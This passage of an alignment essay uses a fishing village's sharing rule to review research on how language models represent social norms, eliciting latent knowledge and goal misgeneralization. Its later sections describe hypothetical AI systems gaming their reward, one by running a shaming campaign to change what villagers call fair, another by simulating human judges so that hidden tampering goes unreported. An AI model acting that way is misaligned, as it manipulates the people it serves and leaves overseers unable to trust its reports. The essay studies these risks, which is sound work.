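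Even with purer ratings, a high score would not show which variable the model used, because the variables have similar values in most of the scenarios. For example, nearly everyone thinks that people shouldn't fight in church, thinks that others agree, and would expect anyone who did to be thrown out. Suppose that a model's ratings exactly matched what people *believe* others endorse. If believed and private endorsement had a correlation of 0.95 across the scenarios, those ratings would explain 0.95², or about 90%, of the variance in private endorsement. A model could therefore score as well as GPT-4.5 while using the wrong variable in every scenario.

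Averages also hide disagreement. If 30 villagers rated the owner's half at 9 and the other 70 rated it at 0, the average would be 2.7. It would also be about 2.7 in a village where everybody mildly disapproved. A model that predicted 2.7 for both villages would get both averages right but would not show that the first village is split.

The four models tested made similar mistakes. The errors of any two had a correlation of between 0.29 and 0.60, so asking several models would not remove all of them. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, perhaps because it treated "reading" as reading a novel rather than a hymn. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models also make societies look more alike than they are and get some of the differences wrong. A model might therefore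 attribute another society's norms to a fishing village.

### Predicting a mistaken belief

People in the climate survey greatly underestimated how many of their compatriots were willing to give, so a model that estimated the actual share instead of people's average guess would be far off. Powdthavee and Geiger asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to estimate the average guess in each of the 125 countries. Developers have since released much stronger models.

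The researchers varied how much they told the models. The shortest prompt named only the country, while the fullest added facts such as average age, income and temperature, as well as the percentage of people who were actually willing to give (62.2% for Argentina, for example). In the fullest prompt, the researchers then reminded the model that it was estimating people's beliefs about others, "not the actual willingness itself".

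The table shows the models' average errors in percentage points. The last column shows how much the error grew when the researchers replaced the true willingness figure in the fullest prompt with a false one.

| Model | Error with the country's name only | Error with the name and the true willingness | Increase with false willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 (could be chance) |
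| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 3.8 |

Including the true figure in the prompt improved the estimates from Claude and Llama but worsened those from GPT-4o mini and Gemini. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini estimated that people underestimated each other by only about 15 and 14 points, roughly half the real gap, because the true figure pulled their estimates of people's beliefs toward it. A model that halved the gap in this way for the village of a hundred would estimate that the villagers think about 47 people endorse the owner's half, when they think 65 do. That estimate would wrongly imply that the villagers see the rule as unpopular.

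The false figures tested whether the models were just remembering the survey, which came out before the training data ended for every model except GPT-4o mini. Powdthavee and Geiger told the models that only 15% of people were willing in countries where most were, and 75% in countries where most were not. The false figures increased the models' errors, whereas wrong country names made almost no difference. They conclude that the models worked out the belief from the willingness figure. They add that Gemini, which had the most recent training data, should have done best if the models had been remembering, but it did worst.

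This explanation fits Claude less well. Suppose that 70% of a country's people are willing to give, and that they guess on average that 43% are. A model that used the false figure of 15%, and adjusted it down because people tend to underestimate each other, would answer less than 15% and be wrong by more than 28 points. Claude's average error grew by less than one point, so it can't have relied much on the false figure. It may have discounted the number as odd, or its answers may have stayed in the same range whatever the prompt said. Its estimated gaps correlated at 0.77 with the real ones, but both gaps are differences from the same true willingness, so they would be correlated to some extent even if Claude had answered 43% for every country.

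Powdthavee and Geiger found that a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about a country by a weight and adds up the results, did about as well as Claude. Its average error on countries left out of the fitting was 4.8 points, compared with 4.6 for Claude. Claude's result is more impressive, because the researchers fitted the regression to the survey's answers from four fifths of the countries and gave Claude no such examples. But the regression has no concept of what people think about each other, and makes its predictions by adjusting the true figure.

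Claude and Llama can predict a mistaken belief fairly accurately, at least in richer countries with good internet access, where all four models did better. But the researchers supplied the fact and asked only for the belief, so this doesn't show that the models have one internal variable for the belief and another for the fact.

### What people would do and what they should do

A villager thinking of breaking a norm will want to know how others would react. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, tested whether language models can predict such reactions. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday breaches of a norm, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. They asked 871 Americans what close friends and relatives, acquaintances, and strangers *would* do about such breaches, and what they *should* do. The options included doing nothing,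 gossiping, confronting the person and telling the authorities. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

The Americans often expected inaction, which made up 22% of their answers about close friends and relatives and 60% of their answers about strangers. The models predicted more punishment, and some greatly overestimated how much acquaintances would gossip. When the question changed from "would" to "should", the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models' answers about friends, relatives and acquaintances also matched people's less well for "should" than for "would".

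Rai and colleagues infer that models are better at learning what people do than at representing normative expectations, but their questions don't quite measure either. A person who says that a stranger should stay out of it is expressing private endorsement. To measure normative expectations, the researchers would have had to ask what people thought *others* would answer. Answers about what observers would do are only expectations, and people may be wrong about how harsh their neighbours are.

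The researchers suspect that people already overestimate how much others would punish, and that models exaggerate this mistake. They warn that models could create pluralistic ignorance this way. Suppose a deckhand asks a chatbot what would happen if he demanded an equal share. The chatbot's answer is that the other crews would shout at him. Most would actually shrug, but he keeps quiet because of the answer. If enough deckhands got the same answer, the owner's half would become more secure, because each would expect more trouble for challenging it.

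### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

A model might learn a group's unfamiliar norm by watching. In *NormGym*, a newcomer spends 200 steps moving around a simulated café or shop that has a hidden rule. A red X appears over anyone who breaks the rule. The newcomer must then carry out errands in the same place without breaking it. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that models can't rely on norms from their training data. Eleven are about allocation, such as which social group may use which seats, or in what order people may claim them.

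Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3% of the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%, so it had more trouble discovering rules than following them. On the allocation rules, it scored 48.5% without being told the rule and 84.8% after being told.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody was allowed within six squares of a member of another group. It saw others make 173 such moves without getting a red X, but dropped this rule only after getting one itself. A newcomer to the village who learned this way might watch a hundred landings and still not know who gets what until someone scolded them.

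In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell a rule from a habit. A small model joins two others that are discussing exam questions. The other two reply "No response" unless the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule from a record of the last ten discussions, even when a leading model replaced the small one. The newcomer did better with an added component that rewrote its messages to fit in with the group.

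They then gave the other two models personal quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the rule. In one case the component output a rule requiring two symbols and the words "side" and "velmish" in every message, when the actual rule required only one of the symbols. The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and used quirks that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer's exam results and rule-following both fell steeply, which Wynn and colleagues interpret as a sign that it kept copying the quirks. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by copying.

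NormGym gives a more favourable result. It took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave everyone else in the simulation an extra habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still followed six of the eight rules perfectly. The difference may come from the feedback, since a red X shows at once who has done something wrong, while "No response." gives no hint of what the mistake was. On a real beach, people often show disapproval in ways closer to silence than to a red X.

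These experiments test only whether a model can find the norm in force. The other characters in NormGym follow a script and have no opinions about the rule. Nobody in either experiment privately rejects a rule or misjudges what the others think of it.

### Simulated groups that hide their opinions

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tried to create groups in which most members do reject the rule. Twenty copies of a model discussed a policy, such as a homeowners' association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. YS instructed 16 of them to oppose it privately and four to support it, and ran 100 such discussions with each of eight models. The share of dissenters who voiced no opposition on balance ranged from 64% (GPT-4o-mini) to 94% (Kimi-K2.7). YS concludes that pluralistic ignorance emerges in groups of language models.

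YS assigned the dissenting majority rather than letting it emerge. The experiment therefore shows how models play dissenters, but it can't show that a group of models would come to reject a rule privately while following it in public.

The instructions also encouraged silence. They labelled the dissenter's view a "private belief", said that others seemed to support the policy, and set the goal of "fitting in". When YS reran the discussions without the remark about the others and without the goal, between 52% and 92% of dissenters still conformed. That is good evidence that those two instructions don't explain all of the conformity. But the rest of the instructions still described who had endorsed the policy, YS had designed the scenarios to make dissent "socially costly", and the four supporters were still told to speak in favour of the policy.

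The scoring also makes the result look stronger. A program counted words such as "concerns" and "harmful" as opposition and words such as "reasonable" as support, and it treated neutral statements as conforming. It would therefore have counted a dissenter who asked what electric leaf blowers cost as conforming, although a listener might have heard doubt in the question. When people checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's discussions, they found more conformity (70%) than the program had (58%), but they also had to label everything as either conforming or dissenting. So the figures measure how many dissenters avoided open opposition, which is more than the number who publicly backed the policy.

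Pluralistic ignorance also requires a false belief about the others, and YS measured this for only three of the models. After the discussion, the dissenters estimated what share of the group privately opposed the policy, which was actually 80%. GPT-4o-mini's dissenters estimated 66% on average, and only 15% of them put it below half. Most of them knew they were in the majority and kept quiet anyway, which isn't pluralistic ignorance. GPT-4o fits better, since 58% of its dissenters thought less than half of the group agreed with them. The figures YS reports for Kimi-K2.7 are inconsistent, because the average estimate can't be 42% if only 0.1% of the estimates were below half.

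YS then had one participant speak out against the policy. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most about a quarter of the discussions for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. Even when the speaker announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% of the group opposed, opposition in Kimi-K2.7's groups never rose by more than 30 points. If its dissenters had kept quiet because they misjudged the others, the poll should have changed their behaviour, unless they didn't believe it. The Saudi husbands did change their behaviour when they learned what other men thought. A forecast based on simulated villagers could therefore badly underestimate the effect of an announcement on the beach.

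*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses Prentice and Miller's study of drinking at Princeton as a test for simulated people. To pass, the simulated students would have to rate themselves, their friends and the average student as the real students did. They would also have to overestimate how alike other students were, as the real students did.

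*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured models' private decisions instead of assigning them. Four copies of a model each decided alone whether to approve a case, such as a suspicious $5 million bank transfer, block it or send it for review. Each copy then read vague comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision. It then made a public decision and estimated what the others had decided privately. Accuracy fell in all nine models, most in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 77% to 29%. Depending on the model, 56% to 77% of the estimates differed from what most of the others had privately decided.

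This experiment comes closest to asking a model about its own judgment and other people's at the same time, and the answers differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong decision that the comments hinted at in 19% of cases, but attributed it to the group in 57%. So it could judge a case one way while reporting that its colleagues judged it another way. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the hinted decision in 59% of cases and attributed it to the group in 44%, so in at least 15% of cases it made the wrong choice without reporting that the others privately favoured it. Sheshanarayana and colleagues therefore don't claim that false beliefs about the group caused the bad decisions.

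The high error rates may be too harsh a measure of the models. The researchers wrote the comments, and a copy could reasonably use them to guess its colleagues' views. The cases also have correct answers under published policies, so the group's acceptance doesn't help make an answer right, as it might for a sharing rule.

### What researchers have found inside models

Language models can get even the simplest questions about belief wrong. If a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", the answer is yes, whether or not X is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions like this, using different verbs, such as "suppose" in place of "believe". With one verb, the models were 50 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false, but with another they were 14 points less accurate.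 A model that seems to confuse belief with fact may therefore do so only for certain words.

Stories about characters with false beliefs have similar problems. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 models, notes that models usually respond to what a character knows, but less reliably than people do. Small changes to a story can also cause them to make mistakes, it notes. Researchers disagree about whether these stories test the same ability in models as in people.

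Studying a model's internals could settle more than studying its answers. Steele and colleagues studied how models separate a believed colour from a real one, then tested beliefs about beliefs. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A villager's belief about what the neighbours endorse has the same structure. In the one model where they could test this, the model used the same store for the colour in nested and simple beliefs, but a separate switch to select the answer for nested ones. They treat this result as preliminary.

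They also found a case in which a linear probe could mislead. Where one model stores the colour, a probe could detect with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from a sentence about belief or one about reality, but the model selects its answer elsewhere. A probe that could distinguish a group's rule from its members' opinions of it might mislead in the same way.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) is more closely related to social norms. A model might go along with a group to be accepted or because the others are probably right, and the paper compares these two reasons. In roughly the first 25 layers of the model, the two kinds of conformity went with changes in different directions. The analysis is unfinished, and it doesn't cover how a model represents a group's rule and the members' opinions of that rule.

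None of these studies examined a model's internals to see whether it separately represents the norm in force, what people privately endorse, and what they believe others endorse. The experiments with cups can't replace such a study, because a sharing rule may depend on what people believe, whereas a cup's colour doesn't.

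## Pointing an AI system at the norm instead of the belief

The designer of the village's machine for dividing the catch has to give it a goal. She could write the goal as "give the owner half", but then the machine would keep giving the owner half after the village changed its rule. She could instead train a model to predict what happens in the village, find the variable inside it that stands for the norm, and make that variable the machine's goal. She would then need a way to tell whether the variable stands for the norm or only for what people believe about it.

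### Selecting a concept as a goal

Wentworth thinks that finding such a variable is harder than getting a model to learn it. In *Alignment By Default*, he argues that any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values somewhere. A designer could search the model for those values directly, or she could give a second system access to the model, train it on labelled examples, and hope that it uses the model's existing concept of human values as an easy way to fit the labels. Wentworth guesses a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they do, he gives a 10–20% chance that a system trained on labels will use it. The labels would have to be good enough to lead the system to the concept, but too noisy for it to learn how people produced them.

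*The Pointers Problem* explains why an AI system's goal should not be a person's estimate of how things are going. Suppose the system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that never make the news. The system may then learn to prefer worlds where killings stay hidden. Similarly, a deckhand wants his proper share of the fish, not just the belief that he got it. But people can also care about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. If villagers want to obey their saint's decree and a priest invented it, the designer has no decree to point the system at.

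Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. They call an unobserved variable a latent. Suppose that two people make the same predictions about some observations, which they divide into two parts. A latent is "natural" if

1. anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part from the other (mediation), and
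2. either part alone is enough to work out its value (redundancy).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. One can estimate it from any small region of the gas, and once it is known, studying one region reveals almost nothing more about the molecules in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent can be calculated from any other latent that fully explains the connection between two parts of a system. This is because the other latent must contain all the information the parts share, which includes the natural latent.

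They don't discuss norms, but their conditions fit the village fairly well. Let the two parts be the spring and autumn landings. If crews usually follow the sharing rule, either season's landings are enough to reveal it. If the landings otherwise vary only by chance, someone who knows the rule learns nothing more about autumn from spring. If both conditions hold, the norm in force is roughly a natural latent. But if some owners cheat in both seasons, the rule doesn't explain everything the seasons have in common, and the model would also have to represent the cheats.

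Private endorsement is not natural over the landings, because nobody can tell from the baskets that 70 of the 100 villagers reject the rule. It may be natural over confidential interviews, since half the villagers' answers would give a good estimate of what the other half think. So the observations the designer chooses affect which concept she is likely to find.

The theorem also implies that if two latents are natural over the same observations, each determines the other. Suppose the norm and people's beliefs about it were both natural and matched throughout the training data. The designer could then calculate either from the other, but she would need cases where they differ to tell whether the variable she had found was the norm or the beliefs.

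### What is so and what people say is so

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar problem with an imagined vault. An AI system guards a diamond, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. The model may have to represent the theft to predict the picture, so the designers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the model represents. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

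At least two reporters would fit those answers. A "direct translator" finds where the model represents the diamond and puts that into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers until somebody fools the camera. If the people labeling the examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake.

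Preferring simpler reporters might not favour the direct translator, because if the model describes the world in enough detail, translating its description could be more complicated than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could vary its answers by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers that fit the video. These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not that they usually would.

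How much harm a human simulator does in the village depends on the question. If someone asks what share the owner gets, a simulator of the whole village will be right about whatever the villagers accept as sufficient, provided Thomasson's argument works. If someone asks whether a crew followed the rule on Tuesday, it will miss the two herring stuck to the crate. If someone asks whether most villagers think the rule is fair, it may answer yes when 70 of them think it isn't.

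### Why more labels may not help

If the norm and people's beliefs about it differ in 2% of cases, and the designer labels 100 cases chosen at random, there is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the sample includes no case where they differ. She would need 149 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

One case where the norm and the belief differ may not be enough to teach the system to follow the norm, since a system that tracks the belief would still get the other 99 right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran to the end anyway. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

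The share of separating cases needed varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was usually in the corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while one with cheese and a dish needed only 1%. The 2% in the village could therefore be plenty or far too little.

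Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success when they trained the mouse on the mazes where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. The mouse then learned to find the cheese even when only 1% of the original mazes were separating cases. The village's designer could similarly search for imagined landings where the norm and the belief recommend very different divisions. But the method requires a correct reward in those cases, which villagers who misjudge each other can't supply.

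Suppose an AI system is graded against villagers' answers to 10,000 questions about whether most people in the village support some rule, and the villagers all misjudge the same 200 cases. A system that correctly reports majority opinion would have 200 answers marked wrong, while a system that reports what villagers believe the majority opinion to be would get full marks. With 100,000 questions and the same error rate, the accurate system would lose 2,000 marks. If each villager were instead wrong one time in five, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong only about one time in ten. Adding more labellers therefore helps when their mistakes are independent, but not when they all make the same mistake.

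Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a system only when people are confident that its answer is wrong. They also suggest training another system to point out how people might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that affect training most. In the village, a warning that people may be hiding their opinions could lead the designer to run a confidential survey. But if she relied on the villagers' confidence alone, she would keep many bad labels, because people can be very sure of what their neighbours think.

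Sometimes the wrong concept does little harm. If a machine divides 1,000 catches of 120 fish each and misplaces two fish in 2% of the catches, it misplaces 40 fish out of 120,000. The same error rate is much worse if the errors fall on the days when the village is deciding whether to change its rule.

Rare cases also matter more when a machine chooses among plans. Suppose it considers 100 plans, each with an independent 2% chance of making people think an unfair division is fair. The probability that at least one plan would do this is 87%. If the machine's reward depends on whether people think the division is fair, it may pick that plan.

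### Four cases that separate the concepts

The designer can build cases in which what people privately endorse, what they believe others endorse, the norm in force and fairness itself lead to different answers. Suppose a boat's owner and three deckhands land 120 fish. The owner gets 60 under a norm that gives the owner half, and 30 under a norm of equal shares.

To include fairness that doesn't depend on acceptance, the designer needs a standard for it, and philosophers disagree about what that standard should be. Under one possible standard, the crew would pay the boat's costs, worth 24 fish, and then share the rest equally, so the owner should get 48 fish and each deckhand 24.

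- **A rule that most reject:** This is the village of a hundred, where most people want equal shares but think that most others support the owner's half.
- **An unnoticed breach:** Everyone in another village gladly pays the boat's costs and then shares equally. Two fish slip under a board in the owner's crate, so one deckhand goes home with 22 instead of 24, and nobody notices.
- **A recent change:** A village accepts that a council of skippers sets the shares. Last night the council cut the owner's share from half to a third, and this morning every crew followed the new rule. Everyone still thinks that owners ought to get half, and knows that the others think so too.
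- **A disputed extension:** A crew in a village with the owner's half pulls up 24 bottles of whisky. Half the villagers think the owner should get 12 bottles, and the other half think the sharing rule covers only fish and everyone on the boat should get six. They all know that they disagree.

| Case and question | Private endorsement | Believed endorsement | Norm in force | Fairness by the standard above |
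|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that most reject: how many fish for the owner? | 30 | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Unnoticed breach: is the deckhand owed any fish? | No | No | Yes, 2 | Yes, 2 |
| Recent change: how many fish for the owner? | 60 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| Disputed extension: how many bottles for the owner? | Split between 6 and 12 | Split between 6 and 12 | No settled answer | 6 |

In the breach case, the villagers approve of the division they think took place. A system that tracks their approval of the *rule* and checks the baskets itself would find the missing fish.

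If a designer tests a system only on rules that most people reject, the designer can't tell whether it tracks the norm or what people believe others endorse, because both give the owner 60 fish. The two give different amounts after the recent change. Getting 60 from the norm assumes a definition like Bicchieri's.

The system needs to be able to answer that the village has no settled rule for the whisky. If the designer insists on a number, the system will have to make one up, and the villagers might adopt it.

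The designer also needs correct labels for these cases. For the breach, she can hide two fish herself and label the landing accordingly. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy for the vault, in which the person who tampers with it also labels the example. They object that a reporter could pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that no person could understand.

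This objection is weaker for the village, where a careful person could find the hidden fish, learn about the council's decision and ask people privately what they think. It would be stronger if the machine were planning how to mislead people. If fairness doesn't depend on acceptance, the designer can't get the label from a survey or a search of the crates and has to rely on a theory of fairness. The system will learn any mistake in that theory.

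### What each goal recommends when opinion becomes public

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers often describe a misaligned system as one whose goal doesn't match the goal people intended. The village's designer first has to decide which goal the system should have.

Suppose the village of a hundred holds a confidential survey and the council reads out the result on the beach, so everyone knows that 70 people want equal shares. The table shows what an AI system with each goal would then recommend for the owner of a boat with 120 fish, if people believe the result and don't change their own opinions of the rule.

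| Goal | Before the announcement | The next morning | Once crews share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private endorsement | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Believed endorsement | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Norm in force | 60 | Probably unsettled | 30 |
| Fairness by the standard above | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Before the announcement, a machine that followed private endorsement would probably cause a quarrel on the beach, while one that followed believed endorsement would help preserve the villagers' mistake. A machine that uses the designer's standard gives the owner 48 fish on all three days, overriding both the old rule and the new one.

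A less obvious problem is that the norm could survive simply because the machine follows it. Before the village bought the machine, ten people in a hundred broke the rule. Now the machine divides every catch, so the villagers see every owner get half. After the announcement, many of them would switch to equal shares if they saw other crews do so, but the machine won't switch until the crews do. The designer could prevent this by letting each crew override the machine and treating the overrides as evidence about the norm.

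### When a system changes what people accept

A system may also score better by changing people's attitudes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would rate exposure to them at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's rating at the time, and it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is always to convert him.

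Suppose the village's machine gets one point a day for each villager who calls the division fair, and equal shares earn it 70 points a day. It could instead give owners half and use the loudspeaker on the beach to praise owners and shame deckhands who complain. Suppose this campaign earns only 20 points a day for the first ten days, but 95 a day after that, once people have been persuaded. After *n* days, where *n* is at least ten, the campaign has earned 200 + 95(*n* − 10) points and equal shares would have earned 70*n*, so the campaign is ahead after day 30. A machine that plans a week ahead would keep equal shares, while one that plans a whole season ahead would start the campaign. The reward favours whichever rule the villagers can most easily be persuaded to call fair, whether or not it is fair.

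The designer could remove this incentive by always using the opinions people held when she installed the machine. But then the machine would keep applying those opinions after the villagers had learned that boats were cheaper and changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. They also point out that good influence can produce the same numbers. A machine that taught the villagers what a boat really costs might lose points at first and gain them later, like the loudspeaker campaign.

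Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the people who judge a possible future from the people who live in it. Before the machine acts, people from the next village could judge whether the predicted results of the loudspeaker campaign are fair. The machine would then gain nothing by making the future villagers easy to please.

This works less well if the goal is to follow the norm in force. A false picture on the vault's camera doesn't bring the diamond back, but a campaign that makes everyone in the village accept the owner's half does make it the rule, and fully informed outsiders would have to agree. So an honest report about the norm doesn't protect villagers from a machine that changes it. The machine could even persuade them to accept whatever it hands out as a fair share, and then it could never break the rule.

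A system can also change a norm without planning to. Suppose it announces each morning how crews will divide the catch that day, and the villagers trust it and know that their neighbours do. The crews will expect and follow the owner's half if the system announces it, but they may follow equal shares if it announces those instead. Both forecasts would be accurate, so an accuracy score can't be used to choose between them.

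*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower feedback loop. An AI system learns people's opinions and repeats them, and people treat what they hear as new evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions. In the paper's model, trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. A group locks onto a false belief if the number of people, times the system's trust in them, times their trust in the system, is more than 1. In a village of 100, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction would be enough.

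The model assumes that there is a true answer and that the group gets it wrong. With a norm, people who start with a false belief about what their neighbours accept may make it true by acting on it. In data from real use, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in people's messages to ChatGPT models fell after new versions came out. But variety rose over time in some cases, and changes in who used the models, or for what, might also explain a drop. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes a similar loop for language, in which machine-produced wording becomes part of how people maintain and change linguistic norms.

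An AI system can slow changes in people's opinions even if it keeps learning from them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values move toward what suits current conditions, while a personal AI assistant pulls them back toward its record of their past values. Suppose villagers think the owner should get 50 of every 100 fish, but cheaper boats now make 40 more suitable. In each round, their opinion moves a tenth of the way toward 40 and three tenths of the way toward the assistant's record, which moves a tenth of the way toward their opinion. If we leave out chance and the influence of neighbours, their opinion after ten rounds is 46.7, compared with 43.5 without the assistant.

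In this example, the assistant delays the change but doesn't stop it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend systems that adapt as values change. But in their model, how much people use an assistant depends on how well it agrees with them, so people can keep using an assistant while both they and it fall behind current conditions.

### Following the norm and criticising it

There are good reasons to build a machine that follows the village's actual norm. An owner may have borrowed money for repairs expecting half of each catch, and crews can plan around a rule they know. A designer whose machine gives him 48 fish instead of 60 imposes a theory that the villagers never chose and that may be wrong. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly that appropriateness, meaning what a community encourages or discourages, is a more useful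 idea for governing AI than alignment. Researchers usually think of alignment as a relation between one person's intentions and one system, but a sharing rule concerns everyone on the beach.

The case for criticising norms is strongest when a norm is unjust or survives by mistake. If the local norm lets high-caste families draw water first, a machine that controlled the well and followed that norm would enforce their privilege every morning, whereas human enforcers sometimes let violations pass. In the village of a hundred, a machine that followed the norm that the owner gets half, and did not disclose people's opinions, would help the mistake persist.

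The designer can give the machine different goals for dividing fish and for answering questions. The machine could divide the catch by the norm in force, but tell anyone who asks that 90 people follow it, that only 30 favour it, and that there are reasons to think it unfair. Unlike the loudspeaker campaign, this would give the villagers claims they could check and dispute. The designer could also set a limit, so that if the village gave owners 80 fish in a hundred, the machine would refuse to divide the catch and leave people to do it by hand.

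Publishing these figures could still count as interference, since the owner's half may collapse once people hear them. But keeping them secret also affects the norm, by helping it survive. Publishing them at least lets the villagers decide what to do without being mistaken about each other.

Publishing the results can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If the machine reported that three of the four people on a boat wanted equal shares, an owner who favoured taking half would know that all three deckhands disagreed with him. The survey should therefore report only a total for the whole beach, and the deckhands need to know this before they answer.
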